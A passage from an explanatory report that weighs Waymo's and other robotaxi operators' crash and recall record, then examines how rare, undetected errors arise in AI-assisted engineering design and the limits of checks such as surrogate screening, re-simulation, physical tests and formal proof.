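Remote help can also fail for many cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and so many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at junctions that a backlog built up. Some cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. The EU regulation requires manufacturers that depend on remote help to include failures of that help in their test scenarios.

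## What does the road record of driverless cars show?

Most public information about driverless cars comes from one company, Waymo. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle, which it calls rider-only miles. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same places.

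| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

The crash counts here follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. They include crashes that other people caused.

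Three serious crashes are few enough that chance could affect the estimated reduction, which has a 95% interval of about 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has the police report, and some reports arrive late.

The reduction is much larger for crashes at junctions than for front-to-rear crashes. At junctions, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have been in 404. Waymo's cars were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, while human drivers would have been in 169. A driverless car can reliably stop at red lights, but it can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

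### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then has to deal with three differences between the two sets of data.

One difficulty in comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers is choosing the unit. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo counts crashes per mile driven by its own cars, so it uses crashed vehicles per mile as the human benchmark. Using crashes per mile instead would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is, because the average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

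People also don't report every crash. A federal study estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

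The third is location. Busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, so Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the areas where its cars drive most. It can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars with fewer safety features. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used claims data covering 25 million miles to test whether newer cars explain the gap. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

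### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The rules at the time required companies to report even trivial contact, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

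The researchers removed the driverless crashes that a human driver would not have reported, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers leave unreported. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name. Their 1,692 records covered 977 separate incidents, of which 736 were usable crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged that a person would or might have reported 159 of these. Waymo cars with no driver accounted for 64 of the 159, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

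The driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, or 68% fewer. They had 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The researchers had marked 39 of the 64 crashes as "maybe" reportable but cautiously counted them. Without them, the overall reduction would have been 88%.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
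|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Waymo's two crashes in about 555,000 miles in Austin are too few to show whether its crash rate there was higher or lower than that of human drivers. The true rate could have been anywhere from one-eighth to almost four times the human rate.

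The San Francisco result is more interesting because Waymo's own figures show its largest reduction in injury crashes there, at 90%. The two studies differ mainly in their crash rates for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury-crash rate at 1.27 per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 6.71, more than five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. The institute's figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo's is weighted towards the dense streets its cars use.

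A gap that large is a good reason not to rely on the exact percentages, but it doesn't overturn the result. In a deliberately harsh comparison, Waymo's latest injury rate of 0.67, which includes minor injuries that someone merely alleged, is still 55% lower than the institute's uncorrected human rate of 1.49.

Some of the reduction in injuries has nothing to do with driving, because in 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo had nobody inside to injure. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so the airbag figures avoid this problem, and they show about the same reduction as the injury figures.

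Critics also point out that cities with driverless taxis haven't become safer, but Waymo drives too little for citywide totals to be a good test. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) reports that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, and that deaths rose from 26 to 27. Waymo drove about 37 million miles in the Bay Area in 2025. By its own benchmark, human drivers would have had roughly 95 police-reported injury crashes over that distance, about 3% of the city's total. Normal variation from year to year can easily hide a difference of that size. The citywide total wouldn't drop at all if people took Waymos for trips they would otherwise have made by bus or not at all.

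### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo still says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. It includes deaths in "serious injury or worse" and doesn't publish a separate rate for them.

There have been at least three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars with no driver:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. The website Humanoid Liability describes it as the first fatal crash involving a truly driverless car.
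- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A Waymo was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind and fell into the road, according to the federal crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A second driver then ran over and killed the motorcyclist and fled, as Boing Boing (2025) reported.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** A car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

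According to these accounts, another driver started the first and third crashes, and the motorcyclist ran into the Waymo in the second. The list excludes the better-known 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car, because that car had a safety driver.

The first two crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles, but the Dallas crash happened after June and outside the five areas. Two fatal crashes in that distance give a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 2.7.

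Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo was in two, a third as many, which is encouraging, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 6% chance of doing at least as well. If Waymo's rate stayed the same, it would have been in about three fatal crashes after 400 million miles, compared with nine for human drivers. The chance of a fleet as dangerous as human drivers doing at least that well would then be about 2%.

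The best estimate for fatal crashes is a reduction of about two-thirds, smaller than the 95% reduction in serious crashes, and the interval runs from 96% fewer to 21% more. Waymo's rates for each city imply that one of its three serious crashes was in the Phoenix area and two were in the Bay Area, so the first two fatal crashes are probably among the three. If so, Waymo had one serious crash that everyone survived, where human drivers would have had about 52.

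It is reasonable to leave out crashes that Waymo didn't cause, but the human figure then has to leave out crashes that the human driver didn't cause. If human drivers cause half of the fatal crashes they are in, they would have caused about three over this distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 5% chance of causing none, so the evidence is about equally strong whether or not these crashes are counted.

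#### Why 275 million miles is not enough

Waymo has almost certainly passed the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. It had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 in the four areas it then reported, and it added 92 million there in the next six months. At that pace, it would have reached 275 million in late July.

But that distance applies only to a fleet with no deaths. With two deaths, the same method requires about 580 million miles. Waymo also doesn't meet the calculation's other conditions, because it has changed its software many times, and its comparison excludes freeways and includes hardly any driving in snow.

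Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, made a similar calculation when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. He estimated that the company would need about 20 years without a death to show that it was as safe as the average driver, and he dismissed as hype its claim that it was already saving lives. The fleet then grew so fast that it did those 20 years' worth of driving in about two years, but with at least one death. The evidence on deaths is better now, but it still doesn't prove that Waymo is saving lives.

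### Faults that crash rates miss

Every car in Waymo's fleet runs much the same software, so a systematic fault in one car is present in all of them. NHTSA's recall form for the school-bus fault described below lists the defect as present in 100% of the vehicles. A fault like this can last for months without causing a crash, and during that time it doesn't affect the crash rate.

#### Stopped school buses

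American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. The recall mentioned earlier happened because, from September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but then drove on too soon.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no known trouble of this kind until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software would sometimes treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would move off to clear the path.

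The car had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly. A backup that looks for undetected obstacles, like the lidar system described earlier, might have prevented a collision with a child, but it wouldn't have stopped the car from passing the bus. The update also shows why evidence from an old version is hard to reuse, since the change was in one part of the software and the fault appeared in how another part behaved.

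Waymo found the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The recall, filed in December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Police had issued 12 citations, and there had been no collisions. A letter listing 19 incidents in Austin had asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, had asked whether it would. Waymo declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

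The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the behaviour was safe. By the rule of three, 19 passes without a collision show only that the chance of hitting someone on each pass is below about 16%. The recall report doesn't give the number of stopped buses the cars met, so outsiders can't calculate the violation rate, the share of those encounters in which a car broke the traffic rule.

The problem also continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, gives these details and adds that five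 other vehicles passed the same bus.

The car responded to its uncertainty as engineers would want, by stopping and asking for help, but the safeguard failed because of the person. The five other vehicles show that human drivers commonly pass school buses illegally too. But those drivers made separate decisions, while a fault in Waymo's software or in its instructions to assistants can affect thousands of cars.

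In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update. The inquiry is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports.

#### Closed freeway lanes

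In the months after Waymo began offering freeway rides, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into work zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents. Five happened on 19 April 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. An average failure rate does not show this kind of clustering.

According to the recall notice, some cars failed to recognise the work zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. At least the first failure was an undetected error.

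Waymo suspended freeway rides in May, as SFist (2026) reported, and recalled all 3,871 cars using its fifth-generation system. The problem came back after it returned to freeways. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said three Waymos had driven into restricted work zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to pass a police car slowing traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

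In November the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. It also filed another recall over closed lanes and said it was still working on a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo's main comparison uses human crash rates for surface streets, so it would have excluded even a serious freeway crash.

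#### Floods, police signals and a child near a school

In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 cars that could drive into standing water on faster roads (Vehicle Safety Recalls, *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway*, 2026). According to NHTSA, a car would slow down and then drive in, which suggests that it had detected something but misjudged the danger. Waymo restricted driving in bad weather while it worked on a fix. Later that month it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas during extreme weather.

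A second recall in November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In one case, a Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of him, and the car then had a collision. The car seems to have detected the officer but not allowed for losing sight of him. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November. The month's two recalls cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

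Investigators are also looking at a crash in which the car may have made no detection error. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA noted that it was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down there before the child appeared. The crash adds one minor injury to Waymo's total, but the total doesn't measure whether its cars drive too fast near schools.

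#### Cruise

The Cruise crash of October 2023, described earlier, shows that a response to a detected problem can do harm. The car detected the collision with the pedestrian but misclassified it as a side impact. Its software was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so the car moved off again.

Cruise then failed to give regulators a full account of the dragging. It took all its driverless cars off the road that month and recalled the software in 950 of them. In 2024 it accepted a consent order from NHTSA over its incomplete reports. Teoh and colleagues name this crash and Uber's in 2018 as the two that were enough to shut down whole driverless programmes. A company's crash rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether its driverless business will be shut down.

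### What other operators do not disclose

American driverless-car companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that only Waymo volunteers the mileage of its driverless cars, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for any other company.

**Zoox**, which Amazon owns, had ten crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person might have reported to the police, none of them in driverless operation. Its crash rate was lower than Waymo's if it drove 10 million miles in that time, but more than twice the human average if it drove 1 million. Zoox has also recalled its software, including in December 2025 because its cars could cross the centre line near junctions.

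**Tesla** started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the institute's study period. At first an employee sat in the passenger seat, but in January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides without one. In 2025 it had NHTSA withhold the descriptions of its taxi crashes as confidential business information. Without them, researchers can't separate a scraped bumper from a serious collision the way Teoh and colleagues did with Waymo's reports.

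**Chinese operators** have the opposite gap, in crash data rather than distance. Baidu, whose Apollo Go is one of the world's largest driverless taxi services, said in late 2025 that its cars had driven more than 140 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel. American reporting rules don't apply in China, and Baidu publishes no crash-by-crash record that outsiders could compare with that distance. In August 2025 one of its taxis drove into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger inside, and nobody outside the company can tell how common such crashes are.

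Teoh and colleagues also found the crash reports hard to use. Companies had filed several reports on the same crash, nearly all the descriptions had parts blacked out, and the injury categories didn't match those the police use. The reports didn't distinguish between a remote worker who steers a car and one who only sends it guidance. A rule change in June 2025 removed many of the trivial reports, but the researchers still consider reading every description unsustainable as fleets grow.

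They want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately, and to stop companies from blacking out whole descriptions. Waymo supports better reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, but legislation on automated vehicles has stalled in Congress. The changes would allow fair comparisons of crashes. Regulators would also need to know how often cars break traffic rules without crashing to catch a fault like the one with school buses before a child is hurt.

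## What do rare errors mean for AI used in engineering and product design?

Engineers use AI to help design machine parts, structures, computer chips and the programs that control machinery. A driving error can do harm within seconds, but a design error does none until someone builds the product, so engineers have time to look for it. If nobody finds it, though, every unit sold has the same error.

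The product itself may contain no AI. A bracket shaped by a neural network is an ordinary piece of metal, and engineers can simulate it, measure it and load it until it breaks. What counts is therefore the error rate after checking:

faulty designs released = designs proposed × share that are faulty × share of faulty designs that pass every check

Copying also changes how the harm is distributed. Suppose a released design has a 1% chance of being faulty, and the maker sells a million units. On average, 10,000 units would be faulty, the same as if 1% of units had random manufacturing defects. But random defects would produce close to 10,000 faulty units every time, while a possible design error would affect either all million units or none.

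### The Pentium division fault

The best-known case involves a chip designed without AI. Intel's Pentium processor, which went on sale in 1993, used a lookup table to divide numbers, and five of the table's 1,066 entries were missing. Most divisions didn't use those entries, but when one did, the chip gave a slightly wrong answer without warning. For example, it calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

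Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed wrong results in his work on prime numbers in 1994 and publicized the fault in Intel's Pentium chip that autumn. Intel said a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, estimated once every 24 days and stopped shipping those computers.

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error per division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
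| Divisions per day that this implies | About 900 | About 4.2 million |
| Time between errors for one user | 27,000 years | 24 days |

The companies agreed about what was wrong with the chip, but their estimates differed by a factor of about 400,000. A factor of 90 came from the numbers being divided. Intel assumed random numbers, and IBM argued that the numbers in real spreadsheets would hit the gaps more often. The rest came from IBM's assumption that people recalculated large spreadsheets for several minutes a day. IBM made a competing processor, and its error estimate was probably too high for most users. But even at Intel's rate, a million users would together get about 37 wrong answers a year.

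Intel at first replaced the chip only for customers who could show they needed precise results. In December 1994, after weeks of bad publicity, it offered a replacement to anyone who asked and set aside $475 million to cover the cost. Intel had to replace the chips themselves, whereas a carmaker can often fix faulty software with an overnight update.

### Why searching for the best design makes errors common

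Engineers have long used simulation to check designs before building them. In finite element analysis, for example, software divides a structure into small pieces and calculates how each one deforms under load, which can take hours for a complicated part. A surrogate model is trained on past simulation results to stand in for the simulation. It can evaluate a new design in a fraction of a second, so an engineer can screen a million candidates instead of a few hundred.

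Suppose that only 100 of a million candidate designs are sound, and that a surrogate model passes all 100 but also wrongly passes 0.1% of the others. It then passes about 1,100 designs, of which about 1,000 (91%) are faulty, even though it classified 99.9% of the candidates correctly.

The same surrogate gives very different results when sound designs are more common:

| Sound designs per million | Faulty designs passed | Faulty share of those passed |
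|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 91% |

The arithmetic is the same as for false alarms from a monitor, except that here the rare cases are the good ones. The surrogate is still very useful, because it raises the share of sound designs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11 and leaves few enough for the engineer to simulate. At an hour each, a million simulations would take one computer 114 years, while simulating the 1,100 designs that pass would take 46 days.

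Choosing the highest-scoring design adds a second problem. Suppose every candidate bracket has a true capacity of 100 kilonewtons, the job requires 110, and the surrogate's predictions have a random error of about 5%. The highest prediction among 10 candidates will be about 108 on average. Among 1,000 it will be about 116, and among a million about 124. The winner of a search through 1,000 brackets therefore appears to have a comfortable margin, but it is 9% too weak. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. Screening more candidates makes it worse because the largest overestimate tends to grow.

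Many searches also use the surrogate to decide what to try next, adjusting a design step by step in whatever direction improves the prediction. This can lead to unusual designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. The error rate measured on typical designs is then a poor guide to the error rate on the designs the search selects.

### Surrogate models: ship structures

*MiDShip* (Bagazinski, Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such a search produces designs that break the rules. The researchers generated structures, each defined by 120 parameters, for the cargo holds of tankers, container ships and bulk carriers. They checked each structure against 25 requirements for thickness, spacing and strength, based on the rules of the American Bureau of Shipping.

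None of 6,020 random designs met all 25 requirements, and the average design failed 13. By the rule of three, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 2,000 designs generated this way would meet all 25.

The researchers trained a surrogate model on 4,816 of the random designs to predict how far each one was from meeting each requirement. They then blended the 25 best random designs to create 500 starting points and adjusted each for 100 steps to reduce the predicted violations. The search kept adjusting for each requirement until the surrogate predicted that the design met it with some margin. Finally, they built a 3D model of each result and calculated the true values.

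Of the 496 designs that produced a valid 3D model, 174 (35%) broke at least one requirement. Most of these broke only one, and none broke more than two. The search reduced the average number of broken requirements from 2.4 in the 25 starting designs to 0.4 in the results.

The study doesn't show how much of the 35% is due to surrogate errors. The surrogate's training data included no design that met every requirement, so the search relied on its predictions for designs unlike those it was trained on. The software also rounded some parameters to whole numbers after the search, which could make a design that barely passed fail.

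These violations are easy to catch. Building a 3D model took about three seconds per design, so the whole set took less than half an hour. Once an engineer discards the 174 failures, the remaining designs meet all 25 requirements. They could still be unsafe, because the requirements don't cover buckling, fatigue, ice or the loads on the ship as a whole. Bagazinski and colleagues point out that meeting the requirements doesn't make a design ready to build.

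### Generated shapes

Topology optimisation software computes where to put a limited amount of material so that a structure is as stiff as possible. The usual method is to simulate the structure, move some material and repeat. Generative models are meant to skip these steps by producing a finished shape directly.

*Optimize Any Topology* (2025) describes a model of this kind whose shapes failed 39% of the time. After 5 to 10 steps of conventional optimisation, the failure rate fell to 16%. Most failures needed only small corrections but were hard to see. In one example, the failed shape looked very similar to the correct one but performed poorly. A strut with a thin gap carries no load, even though the gap may be barely visible. Glancing over the shapes is therefore a weak check. The study also measured stiffness errors only on the shapes that didn't fail, so a low average error would not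 mean that the model was dependable.

*OAT3D* (Chen, Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues, 2026), from a related group at MIT, describes a newer model that designs three-dimensional structures and was trained on about 500,000 optimised ones. The model produces a candidate in 1.2 seconds, about 45 times as fast as conventional optimisation, which takes 55 seconds on the same hardware. But getting within 5% of the conventional result takes ten further optimisation steps, which bring the total to about 15 seconds per structure and reduce the speedup to 3.65 times. Most of those 15 seconds are spent evaluating and correcting the candidate.

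Some errors are much easier to find. In *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026), language models designed parts in computer-aided design software, and a simulation tested them. The most common failures were parts that extended outside the permitted space and parts made of disconnected pieces. Simple geometric checks can catch both before anyone runs a simulation. Failures in the simulation itself were relatively rare.

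Other researchers use a second AI agent as the inspector. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes equations for how a material deforms and another checks that they obey physical laws. The researchers measured how many of the approved equations obeyed those laws, which is the figure a user needs. They also tested a random sample of the rejected equations to estimate how many good ones the inspector discards. As with any pair of models, the two agents may make the same errors.

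### Generated control programs

Many factories use programmable logic controllers, small computers that read sensors, run a program and set motors and valves, usually many times a second. A mistake in the program can go unnoticed until an unusual combination of inputs occurs, such as an operator opening a guard just as a machine restarts.

The construction-safety scripts described earlier show that generated code can run without an error message and still compute the wrong thing. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports failures in code that had passed a much stricter check. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a precise specification, a program and a mathematical proof that the program met the specification, and proof-checking software verified the proof. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 14.8% on another.

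These were short programming exercises, so the percentages don't carry over directly to factory controllers. A controller program may be simpler than some of the exercises, but its specification must also describe how the real machinery behaves. The system also often delivered nothing, and on the second set of problems only 7.8% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. An attempt that produces no verified program wastes time but endangers nobody, unlike a verified program that is wrong, which is an undetected error.

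### What each remedy leaves undetected

Engineers can prevent violations during the search, catch them afterwards, or do both.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for broken constraints | Most large violations | Small violations, and any that the surrogate doesn't predict |
| Constraints built into the design method | All violations of the rules it encodes | Missing rules, and violations introduced by later steps |
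| Re-simulation of finalists | Errors made by the surrogate | Errors in the simulation or the assumed loads |
| Physical tests | Faults that appear under test conditions | Faults that need rare conditions or long use |
| Formal proof | All violations of the specification | Errors in the specification or in the model of the hardware |

#### Penalties

A penalty makes a design score worse when it breaks a rule, but the search may still accept a small violation in exchange for a benefit elsewhere. Suppose a plate must be at least 10 millimetres thick and the search is trying to make it as thin as possible. It minimises

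t + w(10 − t)², for t below 10

where t is the thickness and w is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at t = 10 − 1/(2w). With w = 5, the plate comes out at 9.9 millimetres, and with w = 50 at 9.99. It is always slightly too thin, however large the weight. Engineers can correct for this by aiming above the true limit, as the ship study did, but they have to guess how much margin the surrogate's errors require.

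#### Built-in constraints

Engineers can instead make violations impossible. If the software defines the plate's thickness as 10 + u² millimetres and searches over u, the plate cannot be thinner than 10 millimetres.

Some methods combine the two approaches. *One-Shot Generative Design for Disordered Metamaterials via Self-Organizing Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) designs materials whose irregular internal structure gives them unusual properties. It limits the share of elements whose properties may fall outside the achievable range. Because this limit still allows a few such elements, the method also moves each one to the nearest achievable point after every step.

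A built-in constraint guarantees only the quantity it controls, and later steps can change the design. Bagazinski and colleagues found this when they repaired faulty ship designs using the equations behind the 25 requirements. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol helped them develop the repair procedure, which then ran as ordinary rules. The procedure raised thicknesses to 10–35% above their minimums and bending strength to 35–60% above its minimum, but 1,285 of the 6,237 repaired designs (21%) still broke at least one requirement.

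One cause was a later step in the drawing software that moved stiffeners, the ribs that reinforce a plate, to line them up with neighbouring parts. The required thickness of a bulkhead depends on the spacing of its stiffeners, so a bulkhead that met the requirement could fail it after the stiffeners moved. The repair procedure had also missed some differences between the requirements for container ships and bulk carriers. The researchers found both errors because they checked the final 3D structures rather than the parameters.

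#### Re-simulation

Running the full simulation on the finalists corrects the surrogate's mistakes. If the simulation catches 99% of the 1,000 faulty designs in the earlier example, 10 faulty designs remain alongside the 100 sound ones, and the faulty share falls from 91% to 9%. A manufacturer still wouldn't want to build a randomly chosen design from the remaining 110 without another check.

The second check also has to look for different things, because a surrogate trained on a simulation misses whatever the simulation leaves out. Chen and colleagues, for instance, optimised only for stiffness under fixed loads. A very stiff structure can still buckle, or crack after years of repeated loading, and repeating the stiffness calculation would not reveal either problem.

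Simulations caused serious design errors before engineers used AI. In 1991 the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord during a test before installation. The finite element analysis had underestimated the shear stress in some of the walls by nearly half, so the designers made those walls too weak. Nobody died, but the accident cost several hundred million dollars. A surrogate that reproduced this simulation perfectly would have underestimated the stress by the same amount.

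#### Physical tests

A prototype is subject to all of physics, including effects the simulation leaves out. A bracket that is 9% too weak will probably fail the first time someone applies the full load. Because the fault is in the design, one prototype can reveal a problem that a million units would share.

Faults that depend on rare conditions are harder to find. If 30 prototypes pass a test without trouble, the rule of three implies only that fewer than about 10% of units would fail the same test. The result doesn't apply to conditions outside the test, such as an unusual temperature or ten years of corrosion.

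Testers also need a way to recognise a wrong result. A Pentium could do more than a million divisions a second, so at Intel's figure of 1 error in 9 billion, a random test would have triggered the fault within a few hours on average. But nobody would have noticed unless the test compared each answer with a correct one. Intel's testers found the fault in mid-1994, more than a year after the chip went on sale.

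### Formal proof

After the Pentium fault, chipmakers began to use formal proof on their arithmetic circuits. A proof covers every input that the specification allows, whereas a test covers only some of them. Arithmetic is well suited to proof. The specification for division, for example, is short and everyone agrees on it: the answer must be the true quotient, correctly rounded.

Proving most software correct used to take experts years, but AI has changed this. *log who watches the watchers* describes ten AI agents that built their own version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a larger project with the company Theorem, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

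Developers of these libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs in a few weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that a test program will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing any of its built-in checks. Separate proof-checking software confirmed the results, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Claude also found and patched bugs.

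Fuzz testing could not try every input of that size. But the proofs apply to particular test programs, running on one thread, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. A program that finishes normally with the wrong answer still satisfies the specification unless a built-in check tests for that answer, so a controller with the same kind of proof could still open a valve at the wrong pressure.

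#### A proof is only as good as its specification

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but their examples show limits as well as benefits. They cite an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 express a software package in formal languages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct.

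Vempaty and colleagues show that programs can pass a proof checker without being proved correct. They ran an earlier method, also with Claude Opus 4.7, on a set of simple programming problems, and the checker accepted 99.1% of the results. But 94.7% of the accepted programs made no formal claim about what their output should be, so the checker had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% had a proof that referred to a separately defined requirement. The other programs weren't necessarily wrong, and the method's instructions hadn't asked for formal claims about output, but the 99.1% acceptance rate doesn't measure how many programs were correct.

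A specification can also be too weak. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 meets this requirement, so the checker accepts it, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

A specification can also wrongly exclude valid inputs. *VERINA* (2025) describes a task of choosing k items from a list. An older OpenAI model wrote a specification that required k to be less than the number of distinct items, which wrongly excluded the case where the two are equal. A program proved correct under that specification could do anything in the excluded case. For a controller, that case might be a tank filled exactly to its limit.

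Safety rules for machinery can have similar gaps. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that engineers must state a property before they can verify it. One of his examples is a rule that no more than one traffic light may be green at a time. A junction where every light stays red forever satisfies this rule, so the engineers also need a rule that each light eventually turns green. TLA+, the language Wayne discusses, describes what may happen in a single run of a system, so engineers can't use it to directly state some requirements, such as that a failure must occur less than once in ten million hours.

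There is no proof that a formal statement captures what people meant by it. Dalal reaches this conclusion in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, after using Claude to check about thirty pages of cryptographic arguments, and leaves people to compare the statement with its intended meaning. Software can help by testing the specification. One method that Vempaty and colleagues recommend is to check it against answers known to be wrong. If it accepts any of them, it is too weak. The specification for the largest number, for example, would accept 0. This method finds only the gaps that the chosen wrong answers expose.

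Engineers can more easily prove things about what an AI produces than about the AI itself. The National Academies committee reports that methods for proving that a model withstands small changes to its input don't scale to large neural networks. But if such a network designs a circuit or writes a short control program, engineers may be able to prove that the result has the properties they need, regardless of how the network produced it.

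### Errors in the design tools themselves

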